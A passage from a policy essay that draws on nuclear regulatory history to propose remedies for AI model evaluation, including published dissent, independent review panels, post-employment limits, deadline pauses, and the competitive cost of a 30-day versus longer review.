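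Regulators lose little by publishing dissent. The Japanese public learned why Akira Ishiwatari opposed the operating-period law, whereas the AEC kept quiet about its split over the Fermi reactor. An AI testing body could publish a summary of each evaluation, including any staff objections, within a fixed time after the model's release. The usual objection is that advisers speak more frankly in private, and publishing AI evaluations could also show attackers where a model is weak. Testers could withhold the dangerous details and still disclose that they disagreed about whether the model was ready.

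An outside panel like the ACRS could check the testers' work. If it took the same share of the time as the ACRS did in licensing, it would need one to three days of a 30-day review. The panel needs the right to report publicly and members with no stake in the outcome. Trump's science and technology council, which is writing the force's report on risks, instead advises the president on policy. Sacks, who opposed the June order, now sits on Trump's technology advisory council, apparently the same body. Finding members without such a stake will be difficult, since many of the best-qualified people work for AI companies or own shares in them.

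An AI version of Japan's no-return rule would have to cover companies as well as promoting ministries, because regulators would be more likely to go to companies next. Restricting regulators' next jobs also suits AI better than restricting their previous ones, which would exclude many of the people who know the systems best. But engineers might refuse posts that closed off their careers. Victor, however, thinks enough top engineers worry about AI to staff a good system of review if it pays well. A ban of a year or two, with higher salaries to compensate, might be a workable compromise.

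A regulator can pause a deadline when information is missing, much as the NRA halted its review of Tsuruga 2. For AI, the 30 days could begin only when the testers had working access to the complete model, and pause whenever the company owed them an answer. Companies would fear that officials could extend the pause indefinitely by asking for more information. Testers could address this by listing in advance what they need and giving written reasons for each pause. But pausing the deadline has no effect if the company can release the model anyway, so this remedy depends on a law or a binding agreement.

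### The fear of helping a rival

The strongest objection to all these remedies is that slow regulation may let another country take the lead. Sacks warned Trump that even the voluntary June order would hurt the United States in its race with China. In 1956, Senator Gore made much the same argument for building reactors. The objection is serious, but for AI its strength depends heavily on how long the review takes.

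Suppose an American company is six months ahead of its nearest foreign rival. A 30-day review of every model would reduce that lead, measured by products on the market, to about five months. The loss would not grow with each release, because the company could train its next model while testers examined the last one. A 14-month review would put the rival eight months ahead. The objection that review would give up the lead is therefore weak against a short review and strong against one as long as the NRC's. Even a short review would cost the company some revenue, which pays for research.

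Regulation can also protect a lead. Toby Ord's history of the Manhattan Project, which Hatz reviewed, describes how Soviet spies got past the project's security. A regulator that required companies to guard their models against theft might preserve more of that lead than a month's delay would lose. The testing body would also become a target, since it would hold unreleased models from every company, and it would need very good security.

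Hatz also describes a model by Stafford and colleagues in which spending on safety, such as better testing, can raise the total risk because it encourages competitors to release less mature systems sooner. They found that the danger was especially high between closely matched rivals. Agreement between the rivals would help more than restraint by one of them, and American cooperation on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China offers some precedent. Jeffrey Ding's study of that cooperation found that sharing the more complex technologies took close technical work and a lot of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. Governments that want to share AI safety methods with a rival would face the same difficulty.
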